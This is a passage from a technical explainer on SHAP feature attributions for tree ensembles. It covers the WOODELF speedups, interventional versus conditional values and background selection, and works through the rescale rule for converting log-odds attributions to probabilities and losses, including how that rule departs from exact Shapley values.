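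The values are exact for the background rows the user supplies, but those rows are usually a sample from a larger population. The experiments in *Explainable AI for Trees* used 200 background rows to keep the variance low. In the tree A example, the single-row values for fever have a standard deviation of about 27. Fever's share of 24 would therefore have a standard error of about 2 if estimated from a random sample of 200 such patients, and about 6 from a sample of 20.

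Nadel and Wettenstein report that if the background set has more than 100 rows, the SHAP library uses only the first 100, without warning. If the data are in date order, those rows could all come from the oldest period, so it is safer to draw a random sample first.

Larger backgrounds need a different algorithm, because the time this one takes grows with the number of explained rows multiplied by the number of background rows. *Interventional SHAP Values and Interaction Values for Piecewise Linear Regression Trees* (Zern, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2023) describes a method that avoids this multiplication by computing statistics of the background data in advance. Their program is known as PLTreeSHAP. Nadel and Wettenstein's program, WOODELF, builds on a similar idea.

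The table for tree A shows why this works. It covers 100 background patients with only four calculations, because patients with the same symptoms give the same attributions. In general, a background row affects a leaf's contribution only through the tests it passes on the way to that leaf. WOODELF uses this in four steps:

1. For each leaf, it records which tests on the path each background row would pass, and counts the rows with each pattern of passes and failures.
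2. It works out the leaf's contribution for every possible pair of patterns, one for an explained row and one for a background row.
3. It averages these contributions over the background patterns, weighted by the counts. The result is a table with one entry for each pattern an explained row can have.
4. For each explained row, it finds the pattern at every leaf, looks up the entries and adds them.

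The program reads each background row and each explained row once, so the running time depends on the sum of the two row counts and no longer on their product. Nadel and Wettenstein measured the running time on two large datasets, using ensembles of 100 trees of depth 6.

| | Card fraud (IEEE-CIS) | Network intrusion (KDD Cup 1999) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explained rows | 472,432 | 2,984,154 |
| Background rows | 118,108 | 4,898,431 |
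| SHAP library, CPU (estimate) | 2.4 days | 8 years |
| PLTreeSHAP, CPU | 245 seconds | 44 minutes |
| WOODELF, CPU | 12 seconds | 162 seconds |
| WOODELF, GPU | 10 seconds | 16 seconds |

The paper extrapolates the SHAP library's times from runs with 100 background rows. It reports 10 days for the fraud data, but the measured 177 seconds scales up to 2.4 days. The paper seems to have scaled by the number of explained rows by mistake. The comparison with PLTreeSHAP is also slightly uneven because PLTreeSHAP doesn't support XGBoost, so the paper ran it on a LightGBM model with the same depth and number of trees. Neither problem changes the ranking.

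WOODELF scales poorly with tree depth. At each test on a path, a pair of rows can keep the leaf reachable in three ways: both rows pass, only the explained row passes, or only the background row passes. A path of D tests therefore has up to 3^D pairs of patterns, which is 729 at depth 6 and 531,441 at depth 12. PLTreeSHAP has the same factor. Nadel and Wettenstein say the SHAP library may be faster than WOODELF for very deep trees or small datasets.

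Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026), in *WOODELF-HD*, reduce the factor to 2^D, apart from a smaller term. If both rows pass a test, the leaf's contribution is the sum of its contributions when only the explained row passes and when only the background row passes, so the program computes those two and adds them. For trees of depth 12 on the fraud data, it took under 2 minutes, while the original took 58. With 50 GB of memory, it could handle trees up to depth 21, while the original ran out beyond depth 15.

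All these shortcuts pool the background rows and lose the attributions for each one. The rescale rule converts those attributions separately for each background row, so it still depends on the slower method.

### Hybrid rows that could not exist

Mixing two real rows can produce a hybrid row that would never occur. If the explained row is a man of 74 and the background row is a pregnant woman of 30, some hybrids describe a pregnant man of 74. The trees still return a number, but it may mean very little because few or no training cases resembled that row. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates this with a scatter plot of two correlated features, where some hybrid rows lie well outside the training data.

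In Sarpong and Commey's summary of the dispute that followed, Aas, Jullum and Løland object to using interventional values in risk management because the model's behaviour on impossible rows can give highly correlated features implausibly large attributions. Suppose a credit model computes 10 × income − 9 × spending, and income and spending are almost always equal. For a customer one unit above the background on both, the interventional values are 10 for income and −9 for spending, although the score is only one unit higher. The conditional approach, which averages over similar cases, would give each feature about ½.

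Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum instead recommend interventional values for almost every use, arguing that the conditional approach confuses association with causation. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) has an example in which the model returns its first feature and ignores the second. Suppose each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two agree 90% of the time. When both are 1, the output is 1, which is 0.5 above the average. Interventional values assign all of this difference to the first feature, while conditional values assign 0.3 to it and 0.2 to the feature that the model ignores.

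Whether that is a fault depends on what the explanation is for. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they included body mass index in the explanation, it received conditional credit even though the model had never used it. They suggest that such credit could reveal a model that relies on proxies for a sensitive feature its developers left out. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the example of redlining, in which a lender's model might use a proxy for a characteristic it is not supposed to consider. Chen, Janizek and colleagues admit that simply checking the correlations could also find the proxies.

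They also ran two experiments to show that each approach has its uses. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value under each approach. They then set up to ten features to their averages, in ranked order, and measured how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The log-odds fell much further with the interventional ranking. This was almost certain to happen, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is exactly the change that comes from setting it to its average. Still, the result shows that interventional values correctly describe what would change the model's output, which a rejected applicant needs to know.

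The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. The researchers fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional values found more of the 40 genes because they spread credit to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped. However, an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated features, reduced the need for conditional values, so biologists who want to learn about the genes can change the model instead of the explanation.

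Chen, Janizek and colleagues conclude that interventional values are true to the model and conditional values are true to the data. In the credit example, the interventional values of 10 and −9 look implausible, but they correctly indicate that the score will swing widely if income and spending ever depart from their usual relationship, which a data-entry error could easily cause. They are less suitable for someone who wants to know how income and spending relate to default in the real world.

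The conditional approach also has a practical drawback, because it requires a model of how the features depend on one another. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* proposes a compromise that keeps the interventional definition but restricts it to hybrid rows that resemble real data. This requires a model of which rows are realistic, and errors in that model would affect the attributions.

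### Choosing whom to compare with

Users can avoid some of the unrealistic rows by choosing the background carefully, but changing the background also changes the question they are answering. Chen and colleagues show this with NHANES I, a health survey of the US population. They trained a neural network to predict death within 15 years and explained its prediction for a 74-year-old man. The averaging over background rows is the same as for a tree ensemble.

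When the researchers compared the man with everyone in the survey, his age and sex had large effects, because many of the others were younger or female. When they compared him only with older men, his sex no longer had an effect, his age had a smaller one, and his physical activity had a much larger one. He was active, and older people are less active than the general population, so his activity set him further apart from them. An epidemiologist would probably find the second explanation more useful, because it is already well known that a man of 74 is at greater risk than a woman of 30.

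If every background row is male, swapping the man's own sex into a hybrid row changes nothing, so sex gets a value of zero. In a tree ensemble, a feature also gets zero when the two rows differ on it but fall on the same side of every threshold for it. A zero therefore means only that the feature played no part in this comparison, and the model may still use it.

Using a single background row makes this problem especially likely. When Chen and colleagues explained an image classifier using an all-black image as the background, dark pixels received almost no credit, even where they seemed important to the picture. The dark pixels received much more credit when the background was 1,000 random training images.

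To choose a group less arbitrarily, they divided the people in the survey into eight clusters by age and sex. They recommend clustering on meaningful characteristics that a person can't change, so that the explanation focuses on those a person can change. Rows in the same cluster are also more alike, which should make impossible hybrids less common, although the other features are still correlated.

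One test of the older-male background replaced features with the average for older men, in order of importance, and measured the effect on the prediction. The older-male background ranked the features better than the general background did, but the test favours it because the replacement values came from the same group. A general background would still be the right choice for explaining why the man's risk is higher than the population average.

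## The rescale rule, step by step

For each background row b, interventional TreeSHAP divides f(x) − f(b) among the features, where f is the raw output and x is the explained row. The rescale rule converts these shares into another unit by multiplying them all by the same number, the rescale factor:

r(b) = [ g(f(x)) − g(f(b)) ] / [ f(x) − f(b) ]

Here g is the transformation, such as the logistic function for a probability or the log loss for an error. In the hospital example, the older patient's log-odds are 5 higher than the younger one's, and the predicted probability is 0.833 higher. The factor is therefore 0.833 / 5 = 0.167 in probability per unit of log-odds. Multiplying by it converts age's share from 3 to 0.500 and blood pressure's share from 2 to 0.333.

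When there are several background rows, each has its own factor. Let φᵢ(b) be the Shapley value of feature i in the comparison with b, and let R be the number of background rows. The converted attribution is:

ψᵢ = (1/R) Σ_b r(b) × φᵢ(b)

A program can apply the rule in four steps:

1. Run the model on x to find f(x), and compute g(f(x)).
2. For one background row b, find f(b) and g(f(b)), and run interventional TreeSHAP on the pair.
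3. Compute r(b), multiply every feature's attribution by it, and add the results to a running total for each feature.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other background rows, then divide the totals by R.

The conversion adds very little to the running time. It takes one division for each background row and one multiplication for each feature, whereas TreeSHAP walks through every tree. The results of a single TreeSHAP run can also be converted to several units, such as probability and loss, because only the factors differ.

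### Why the converted shares add up

For a single background row, the factor is the same for every feature, so it can move outside the sum:

Σᵢ r(b) × φᵢ(b) = r(b) × Σᵢ φᵢ(b)

= r(b) × [ f(x) − f(b) ]

= g(f(x)) − g(f(b))

The second line uses the efficiency of the raw Shapley values, and the third cancels the denominator of r(b). Averaging over the background rows gives:

Σᵢ ψᵢ = g(f(x)) − (1/R) Σ_b g(f(b))

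The converted attributions therefore sum to the explained row's transformed output minus the background's average transformed output. For probabilities, that average is the mean of the background rows' probabilities, which can be far from the probability that corresponds to their average log-odds.

The proof uses only one property of Shapley values, efficiency, and Chen and colleagues point out that the rule works with any efficient attribution method. It would even give a correct total with a method that assigned all of f(x) − f(b) to a randomly chosen feature, so a correct total is not evidence that the rule has divided it fairly.

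### An example with two background rows

Suppose a model has two features, A and B, and two trees. One tree tests only A and the other tests only B, so the log-odds are the sum of a term for A and a term for B.

| Row | Term for A | Term for B | Log-odds | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explained row x | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.881 |
| Background row b1 | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0.119 |
| Background row b2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0.998 |

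In a model this simple, each Shapley value for the log-odds is the difference between two terms. Compared with b1, A contributes 1 − (−2) = 3 and B contributes 1 − 0 = 1. Compared with b2, A contributes 1 − 2 = −1 and B contributes 1 − 4 = −3.

The two rescale factors are:

r(b1) = (0.8808 − 0.1192) / (2 − (−2)) = 0.1904

r(b2) = (0.8808 − 0.9975) / (2 − 6) = 0.0292

Both are positive, because the logistic function always rises. Multiplying the log-odds attributions by these factors gives the probability attributions, which agree with their sums apart from rounding:

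| | A, log-odds | B, log-odds | Rescale factor | A, probability | B, probability | Sum, probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compared with b1 | +3 | +1 | 0.190 | +0.571 | +0.190 | +0.762 |
| Compared with b2 | −1 | −3 | 0.029 | −0.029 | −0.088 | −0.117 |
| Average | +1 | −1 | | +0.271 | +0.051 | +0.322 |

The total should equal the explained row's probability minus the average probability of the background rows. The average is (0.1192 + 0.9975) / 2 = 0.5584 and the explained row's probability is 0.8808, so the difference is 0.322, which matches the total.

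B's average attribution is negative in log-odds because the −3 from the second comparison outweighs the +1 from the first. It is positive in probability because a unit of log-odds converts to about 6.5 times as much probability in the first comparison as in the second. The first comparison goes from −2 to 2, across the steep middle of the logistic curve, while the second goes from 6 to 2, mostly along the flat part near the top.

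Exact Shapley values for the probability would also be positive for B (about +0.287 for A and +0.036 for B), so the shortcut did not cause the change of sign.

### Why one ratio is not enough

Averaging the log-odds attributions first and converting the averages with a single ratio would be simpler, but it fails in this example. The ratio would be the explained row's probability minus the average background probability, divided by the same difference in log-odds. The probability difference is 0.322, but the average background score is (−2 + 6) / 2 = 2, the same as the explained row's score, so the denominator is zero. No other multiplier would work either, because the average attributions are +1 and −1, and any multiple of them sums to zero instead of 0.322.

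Results are still poor when the denominator is only close to zero. Suppose B's term for b2 is 3.8 instead of 4, so that b2 scores 5.8. The average log-odds attributions are then +1 for A and −0.9 for B, and the single ratio is 0.3227 / 0.1, or about 3.23. A would receive +3.23 and B would receive −2.90. The sum is right, but neither value makes sense as a share of a probability, since no change in a probability can exceed 1 in size. Converting row by row gives +0.270 for A and +0.052 for B, almost the same as before.

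Averaging the two factors avoids the division by zero but gives the wrong total. The average factor is 0.110, which gives A +0.110 and B −0.110. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which this method leaves out. The covariance between the factor and the attribution is 0.161 for both features. Adding it gives the correct values, +0.271 for A and +0.051 for B.

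More generally, the average log-odds attributions aren't enough for the conversion, because two backgrounds can share them and still have different probability attributions. For example, a background with a single row whose terms are 0 for A and 2 for B also gives averages of +1 and −1. But that row has the same probability as the explained row, so the probability attributions must sum to zero instead of 0.322.

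For this reason, the rule can't use the pooled results of WOODELF or PLTreeSHAP. Path-dependent TreeSHAP doesn't work either, because it has no individual scores f(b) to put into the formula.

### When the two rows have the same score

The denominator can also be zero for a single background row, if f(x) = f(b). Chen and colleagues then set the ratio to 0, so the row adds nothing to any feature's total but still counts in R. Efficiency still holds, because two rows with the same raw output also have the same transformed output, so their attributions should sum to zero. For a loss, two rows with the same raw output are sure to have the same transformed output only if the calculation uses the explained row's outcome for both.

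This convention would not fix the single-ratio method. In the example with A and B, it would give both features zero, although their attributions should sum to 0.322. The convention preserves the total only when the numerator is also zero, which is always the case with a single background row but not with a set of them.

If x and b reach the same leaf in every tree, all the attributions are zero before the conversion, so the convention is harmless.

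The convention loses information when two rows have the same score because feature effects cancel. Suppose both rows score 0, but feature A contributes +2 and feature B contributes −2. The convention gives both features a probability attribution of zero. Exact Shapley values would be about +0.381 for A and −0.381 for B, because each feature changes the probability of the hybrid rows.

It also creates a jump in the attributions at ties. As f(b) approaches f(x), the rescale factor approaches the slope of g, which for the logistic function is p(1 − p), or 0.25 at a score of 0. If a background row scored 0.001 instead of 0, A's contribution of about 2 would become about 0.5 in probability, but with an exact tie it becomes 0. Using the slope as the factor for ties would remove the jump. Efficiency would still hold, since the raw attributions sum to zero in a tie and so does any multiple of them.

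One tie among hundreds of background rows will usually make little difference to the average. Ties are most likely in small ensembles, which can produce only a few distinct scores. In large ensembles, near-ties are probably more common. In a near-tie, the numerator and denominator are both differences between nearly equal numbers, so rounding can distort the ratio. Using the slope for very small differences would also help with this.

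### From neural networks to trees

The rescale rule comes from DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's value in a neural network on the explained input with its value on a reference input. A typical neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a non-linear function.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the rule for a non-linear function with one input. If the input differs from its reference value by Δx and the output differs by Δy, the function's multiplier is Δy/Δx. The rescale factor is this multiplier for the function that converts the trees' raw output into a probability or loss.

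DeepLIFT combines multipliers as the chain rule combines derivatives, by multiplying them along each path from a feature to the network's output and then adding the products. For a weighted sum, each input's multiplier is its weight. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule is equivalent to backpropagation, the standard way of computing a network's derivatives, except that the ratio [f(z) − f(z̄)] / (z − z̄) replaces the derivative at each non-linear function f, where z̄ is the reference value of the input z.

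The ratio measures the function's average slope between the two inputs, whereas a derivative measures its slope at one point. For example, suppose a function returns zero for inputs up to 10 and the excess above 10 for larger ones, so an input of 10.1 produces an output of 0.1. The older gradient method multiplies the input by the derivative at that point, which is 1, so it credits the input with 10.1 and the threshold with −10. With a reference input of 0, DeepLIFT credits the input with 0.1, the change in the output.

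Derivatives cause a similar problem on the logistic curve. The slope at the explained row's score of 2 is 0.105. If this slope replaced the rescale factor, the two features would receive 0.315 and 0.105 in the comparison with b1, for a total of 0.420, but the probability rises by 0.762. In the comparison with b2, the total would be −0.420, but the probability falls by only 0.117.

Shrikumar and colleagues credit Lundberg and Lee with noticing that DeepLIFT is a fast approximation to the Shapley values if including a feature means switching it from its reference value to its actual value. Interventional TreeSHAP defines a known feature the same way in its hybrid rows.

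DeepLIFT also has a more elaborate rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately. The preprint that Lundberg and Lee cited did not yet include this distinction, so they built on the simpler rule. Chen and colleagues later described both rules in terms of groups. The Rescale rule treats all the inputs to a neuron as one group, assigns the group the whole change in the output, and divides that change among the inputs in proportion to their contributions before the non-linear step. RevealCancel uses two groups and computes each group's exact Shapley value before dividing it among the group's members. More groups can be used, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of groups.

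Like a neuron, a tree ensemble ends by applying a non-linear function to a sum, in this case the sum of the trees' outputs. TreeSHAP can supply each feature's contribution to that sum, so the rescale rule only has to handle the last step. *Explainable AI for Trees* describes how Lundberg and nine colleagues came to combine the two. They wanted to explain a model's loss and turned to the approximation from Deep SHAP, which goes through the background rows one at a time. The original, path-dependent TreeSHAP could not do this. That was one reason they developed interventional TreeSHAP, though people now often defend it on causal grounds.

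Deep SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee first proposed it, compared the explained row with a single average of the background rows. In the example, the average row has terms of 0 for A and 2 for B, and its score is 2, the same as the explained row's. Under the zero convention, neither feature would therefore receive any credit. G-DeepSHAP, the version by Chen and colleagues, compares the explained row with each background row separately and would give the correct total of 0.322.

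### What the SHAP library offers

In the SHAP library for Python, the user chooses the unit with the `model_output` argument. The default, "raw", explains the trees' own output without conversion. This is normally the right setting for explaining probabilities from a scikit-learn random forest, because the forest already outputs probabilities and no approximation is needed.

The "probability" option gives attributions that, together with a reference value, add up to the predicted probability. The "log_loss" option does the same for the loss on each row, using the true outcomes, which the user passes as y. The library stores the reference value as expected_value. It is the same for every explained row when the output is a probability, but depends on the row's outcome when the output is a loss. In the hospital example, the reference loss is 2.127 if the older patient dies and 0.127 if the patient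 survives.

Both options work only with interventional TreeSHAP, so they need background data. According to SHAP's documentation, 100 to 1,000 random rows are enough. Chen and colleagues found that 1,000 background rows gave consistent attributions in their tests. They suggest repeating the explanation with different samples to check whether the results agree. In SHAP, the 100-row limit reported by Nadel and Wettenstein would prevent a user from using 1,000 rows.

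Version 0.47 of the library changed the default treatment of absent features from "interventional" to "auto". Without background data, the new default uses path-dependent TreeSHAP, which can't produce probabilities or losses. Setting "interventional" explicitly doesn't solve this, because according to the documentation, doing so without background data will raise an error in future.

SHAP's documentation loosely describes the "log_loss" option as explaining "the natural logarithm of the model loss function". The log loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, not the logarithm of a loss. In the hospital example, if the older patient dies, the log loss is 0.049, and the natural logarithm of that number would be −3.02. The same entry describes the attributions as summing to the log loss, which omits the reference value of 2.127. They sum to 0.049 − 2.127 = −2.078, and adding the reference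 value gives the loss. The description of the returned values elsewhere on the page is correct on this point. An older edition of the documentation has nearly the same wording for the option.

The library can check automatically that the attributions add up to the model's output, but only when it is explaining the raw output. Users who choose "probability" or "log_loss" can check this themselves in one line of code, by adding expected_value to the sum of a row's attributions and comparing the result with the probability or loss computed directly from the model.

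The documentation does not explain how the library calculates the converted values. *Explainable AI for Trees* uses the rescale rule, so the library presumably does too. A test with one background row can show whether any installed version does. In the hospital example, with the younger patient as the only background row, the rescale rule gives 0.500 for age and 0.333 for blood pressure, while exact Shapley values for the probability are 0.532 and 0.301. With a single background row, the rescale rule also leaves the features' proportions unchanged, so a user can test a real model by checking whether the proportions are the same in the "raw" and "probability" results. Adding a second background row with the same score as the explained row would show how the library treats ties.

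### Other software

Several other packages for explaining tree ensembles differ in whether they convert the results. H2O, an open-source machine-learning platform, has an output_space option that scales the contributions linearly so that they sum to the prediction. According to its documentation, the results are only approximate, even for models where H2O can otherwise compute exact values. The *interpret_community.shap.tree_explainer module* in interpret-community, a Python package of explanation tools, has a "probability" option that approximately scales log-odds values to probabilities.

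These two descriptions fit both the rescale rule and a single ratio applied to the averages, which fails completely in the example. With either method, the attributions sum to the right total when the denominator isn't zero, so a user can't tell which one the package uses by checking the total. If the package allows it, the user can find out by choosing two background rows with very different scores and comparing the results with a calculation by hand.

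shapiq, a Python package that also computes interactions between features, supports both the path-dependent and the interventional approach. Its tree explainer has no named setting for probabilities or losses. It can use WOODELF for large datasets, though not for this conversion.

Users can also apply the rule themselves if a package returns attributions for individual background rows. H2O does this when the user supplies background data and sets output_per_reference to true. CatBoost, a gradient-boosting library, computes interventional TreeSHAP values when the user supplies reference data, and passing it one reference row at a time gives the φᵢ(b) the formula needs. For each background row, the user then computes the factor from the two rows' raw scores and multiplies the attributions by it, and finally averages the results over all background rows. Calling the library once for each background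 row is slower than using a built-in option, but the user can choose any transformation and decide how to handle ties.

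## Where rescaled values differ from exact Shapley values

The rescale rule always distributes the right total, but it doesn't usually give each feature its exact Shapley value for the transformed output. *Explainable AI for Trees* describes the approach as a "compositional approximation". The example with features A and B shows the gap. In the comparison with background row b1, there are four hybrid rows:

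| Features taken from x | Log-odds | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | −2 | 0.119 |
| A | 1 | 0.731 |
| B | −1 | 0.269 |
| Both | 2 | 0.881 |

A raises the probability by 0.612 and B raises it by 0.150, whichever comes first, so these are the exact Shapley values. The rescale rule gives A 0.571 and B 0.190. The total is the same, but the rule overstates B's value by about 27%.

### One slope for every feature

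The rescale factor is the average slope of the transformation g between the two raw outputs. If g′ is the slope of g, then:

r(b) = ∫₀¹ g′( f(b) + t × [ f(x) − f(b) ] ) dt

At t = 0.3, the raw output has moved 30% of the way from f(b) to f(x), as if every feature had made 30% of its contribution. The rescale rule therefore treats the contributions as growing together and converts them all at the same rate. The exact Shapley calculation adds each feature in a single step, so a feature's conversion rate depends on the part of the curve that its step covers.

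In the example, the average slope of the logistic curve from −2 to 2 is 0.190. A raises the log-odds from −2 to 1 or from −1 to 2. Both steps cross the steep middle of the curve, so the average slope over each is higher, at 0.204. B raises the log-odds from −2 to −1 or from 1 to 2, where the average slope is only 0.150.

Integrated Gradients, an attribution method for neural networks, also averages slopes along a straight line between two inputs. Sarpong and Commey report that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule approaches Integrated Gradients as the input increments shrink. For a single transformation of fixed raw contributions, the two agree exactly for increments of any size. The rule therefore divides the total in a recognised way, though not in the same way as the Shapley value.

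In Chen and colleagues' one-group description, the group's Shapley value is the whole change in the output, so all the error comes from dividing that change in proportion to the raw contributions. If A and B in the example were each in their own group, the values would be exact.

### When the rule is exact

If g is linear, with g(z) = αz + β, the rescale factor is α for every background row. The exact values also scale by α, so the rule is exact even if the features interact. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this for a chain of linear models. Their proof cancels the difference between the two rows' scores, so it works only if that difference is nonzero. If the scores are equal, their convention for a zero denominator gives every feature a value of zero, while the exact values are α times the raw ones.

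The rule is also exact for squared loss if the raw output is additive, meaning that each feature changes the prediction by a fixed amount whatever else is known. Let cᵢ be that amount for feature i, and let z be the prediction just before feature i joins. Adding the feature changes the loss by:

(y − z − cᵢ)² − (y − z)² = cᵢ × (2z + cᵢ − 2y)

In a random order, each of the other features comes before i half the time. The average value of z is therefore f(b) plus half of the others' contributions:

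average z = f(b) + ½ × [ f(x) − f(b) − cᵢ ]

Putting this into the first equation gives the exact Shapley value:

cᵢ × [ f(x) + f(b) − 2y ]

The total change in loss, (y − f(x))² − (y − f(b))², equals (f(x) − f(b))[f(x) + f(b) − 2y], so the bracket is the rescale factor.

To check this with numbers, suppose the scores in the example are a regression model's predictions and the true value is 3. The prediction moves from −2 to 2, and the squared loss falls from 25 to 1. The rescale factor is 2 − 2 − 6 = −6, so A receives −18 and B receives −6. Enumerating both orderings gives the same values. A lowers the loss by 21 if it comes first and by 15 if it comes second, an average of 18.

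The same derivation works for any quadratic g. It fails for ties only because of the zero convention. Using the slope of g as the factor there would make the linear and quadratic cases exact without exception.

An ensemble is always additive if each of its trees tests only one feature. Most boosted models have deeper trees, so few users can rely on this result.

### How the error grows

A short stretch of the logistic curve is close to a parabola, so if the raw output is additive, the rule is accurate for two rows with similar scores and small contributions. The table shows what happens as the scores move further apart. In every row of the table, A contributes three times as much log-odds as B.

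| Change in log-odds | A, exact | A, rescaled | B, exact | B, rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.2 to 0.2 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.354 | 0.347 | 0.109 | 0.116 |
| −2 to 2 | 0.612 | 0.571 | 0.150 | 0.190 |
| −4 to 4 | 0.863 | 0.723 | 0.101 | 0.241 |

In the last row, B's rescaled value is more than twice its exact value. Log-odds differences as large as the one in that row are common when a confident classifier is used to compare a high-risk case with a low-risk one.

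The number of features also matters, because the rescale rule works best when the change is made up of many small contributions rather than a few large ones. Suppose that 40 features each add 0.1 to the log-odds, for a total change of 4. When about half of them have joined, the score is usually near the midpoint, much as the rule assumes. If each feature has joined with probability ½, the standard deviation of the score is half the square root of Σcᵢ², where cᵢ is the contribution of feature i. This is 0.32 for the 40 small features, but 1.58 for two features that contribute 3 and 1, which also total 4.

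### Contributions that cancel

Suppose the background row has log-odds of −2, A adds 3 and B subtracts 3. The explained row then also has log-odds of −2, so the zero-denominator convention gives both features zero. The hybrid rows have log-odds of 1 with A alone and −5 with B alone. A raises the probability by 0.612 if it comes first and by 0.113 if it comes second, so its exact Shapley value is 0.362, and B's is −0.362.

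Using the slope at −2 instead of zero would give 0.315 and −0.315, which are much closer to the exact values. But the slope is a poor substitute when the contributions are larger and the curve is flat at the endpoints. From a score of −6, with contributions of +8 and −8, the slope gives 0.020 and −0.020, while the exact values are 0.440 and −0.440. The ordinary formula is no better when the contributions nearly cancel. With +8 and −7.9, it gives A 0.021, while the exact value is still 0.440.

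The rule fails here because the factor depends only on the curve between the scores of x and b. A alone takes the log-odds from −6 to 2, across the steepest part of the curve, but this can't be inferred from those two scores. The rule could fail in the same way for the credit model with contributions of 10 for income and −9 for spending, if that model's score is in log-odds.

DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule groups positive and negative contributions separately. It gives the exact values here because each group has only one feature. A user could adapt the rule to trees by running the ensemble on two extra hybrid rows for each background row, one taking only the positively credited features from x and the other taking only the negatively credited ones. Dividing a group's value among several features would still be approximate.

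### Interactions between features

The rescale rule is no longer exact for squared loss when features interact. Suppose the true value is 0 and a tree predicts 0 when neither feature A nor feature B is taken from x, 2 when only A is, 0 when only B is, and 1 when both are. The squared losses are then 0, 4, 0 and 1.

| | A | B | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw Shapley values | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
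| Rescaled values for squared loss | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Exact values for squared loss | 2.5 | −1.5 | 1 |

The rescale factor is 1 because the prediction and the loss both rise from 0 to 1. The factor does not depend on the loss of 4 when only A is known.

An additive model in which A always adds 1.5 and B always subtracts 0.5 has the same endpoints and raw Shapley values as the previous model, but its exact values for squared loss are 1.5 and −0.5. No formula that uses only the raw attributions and the two endpoint scores can be right for both models. An exact method needs the scores of the hybrid rows, which TreeSHAP has condensed into one number per feature.

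Interactions can give a feature's rescaled value the wrong sign. For example, a classifier might have log-odds of −5 for the background row, −3 with A from x, 1 with B from x and −0.5 with both. A adds 2 if it comes first and subtracts 1.5 if it comes second, so its raw Shapley value is +0.25. The increase is on the flat part of the logistic curve, where it adds only 0.041 to the probability, while the decrease is on the steep part and subtracts 0.354. A's exact Shapley value for the probability is therefore −0.156, but its rescaled value is +0.021.

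This can't happen with an additive log-odds score and a single background row, because each feature then moves the probability in only one direction and the rescale factor is positive.

### Which guarantees are lost

For a single background row, the rule keeps some of the Shapley values' properties and loses others:

| Property of exact Shapley values | Rescaled probability or log loss | Rescaled squared loss |
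| --- | --- | --- |
| The attributions add up to the change in the output | Kept | Kept |
| A feature that never changes the transformed output gets zero | Kept | Lost |
| Interchangeable features get equal shares | Kept | Lost |
| Consistency | Lost | Lost |
| Implementation invariance | Lost | Lost |

The columns differ because squared loss can be the same for two different predictions, whereas probability and log loss always change with the log-odds. Suppose the true value is 0 and the prediction is −1 with neither feature, 1 with A, 2 with B and −2 with both. The losses are 1, 1, 4 and 4, so A never affects the loss and B always adds 3. The exact Shapley values for the loss are therefore 0 for A and 3 for B. The raw Shapley values are −1 for A and 0 for B, and the rescale factor is −3, so the rule gives 3 to A and 0 to B.

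The rescale rule breaks consistency, which requires that a feature's share not fall if its marginal contributions don't. In the earlier example with b1, if the tree that tests B is left out, A raises the probability from 0.119 to 0.731 and receives 0.612. Putting B's tree back leaves A's marginal contribution at 0.612, whether or not B is known, but lowers A's rescaled share to 0.571. Comparing rescaled values between two versions of a model is therefore risky, because a feature's share can change when only another feature's effect has changed.

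Implementation invariance means that two models that compute the same function receive the same attributions. Interventional TreeSHAP has this property for the raw output, but the rescale rule does not, because its result depends on where the raw output ends and the transformation begins. For example, a single tree with the probabilities 0.119, 0.731, 0.269 and 0.881 in its leaves would make the same predictions as the classifier with two trees and a logistic function. TreeSHAP would give A 0.612 and B 0.150 for the single tree, without rescaling, while the rescale rule gives them 0.571 and 0.190 for the two-tree classifier.

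Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their generalised rule does not guarantee implementation invariance. They suggest using it to debug models or find scientific leads to study further. For high-stakes decisions, they say it may be better to run a method with full guarantees to completion, or to use a directly interpretable model.

### Why exact values are hard to compute

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that when features are independent, computing Shapley values is essentially as hard as computing the model's average output. A program that can compute this average for any set of feature probabilities can repeat the calculation with different probabilities, then recover the Shapley values by solving a system of linear equations.

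The average of a sum of trees is easy to compute because it equals the sum of the trees' averages. The average of a logistic function of that sum can't be computed this way. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing the average probability predicted by a logistic regression is #P-hard, even if the features are binary and all combinations of them are equally likely. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. Their proof starts from one of these problems, counting the ways to split a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums.

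The result extends to boosted classifiers, because an ensemble of one-split trees on yes-or-no features is a logistic regression. It does not settle the question for interventional TreeSHAP, where the user supplies a list of background rows and the average output is easy to compute by running the model on each row.

Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, proved that exact Shapley values can be hard to compute even with a single background row. Their proof uses a voting game in which each player has a number of votes and a coalition wins if its votes reach a quota. A player is a dummy if joining never turns a losing coalition into a winning one, and deciding whether a given player is a dummy is known to be hard. The proof turns the game into a logistic function of a weighted sum, steep enough to jump from almost 0 to almost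 1 at the quota. Each player becomes a feature equal to 1 in the explained row and 0 in the background row. A feature's Shapley value then exceeds a small threshold only if its player is not a dummy.

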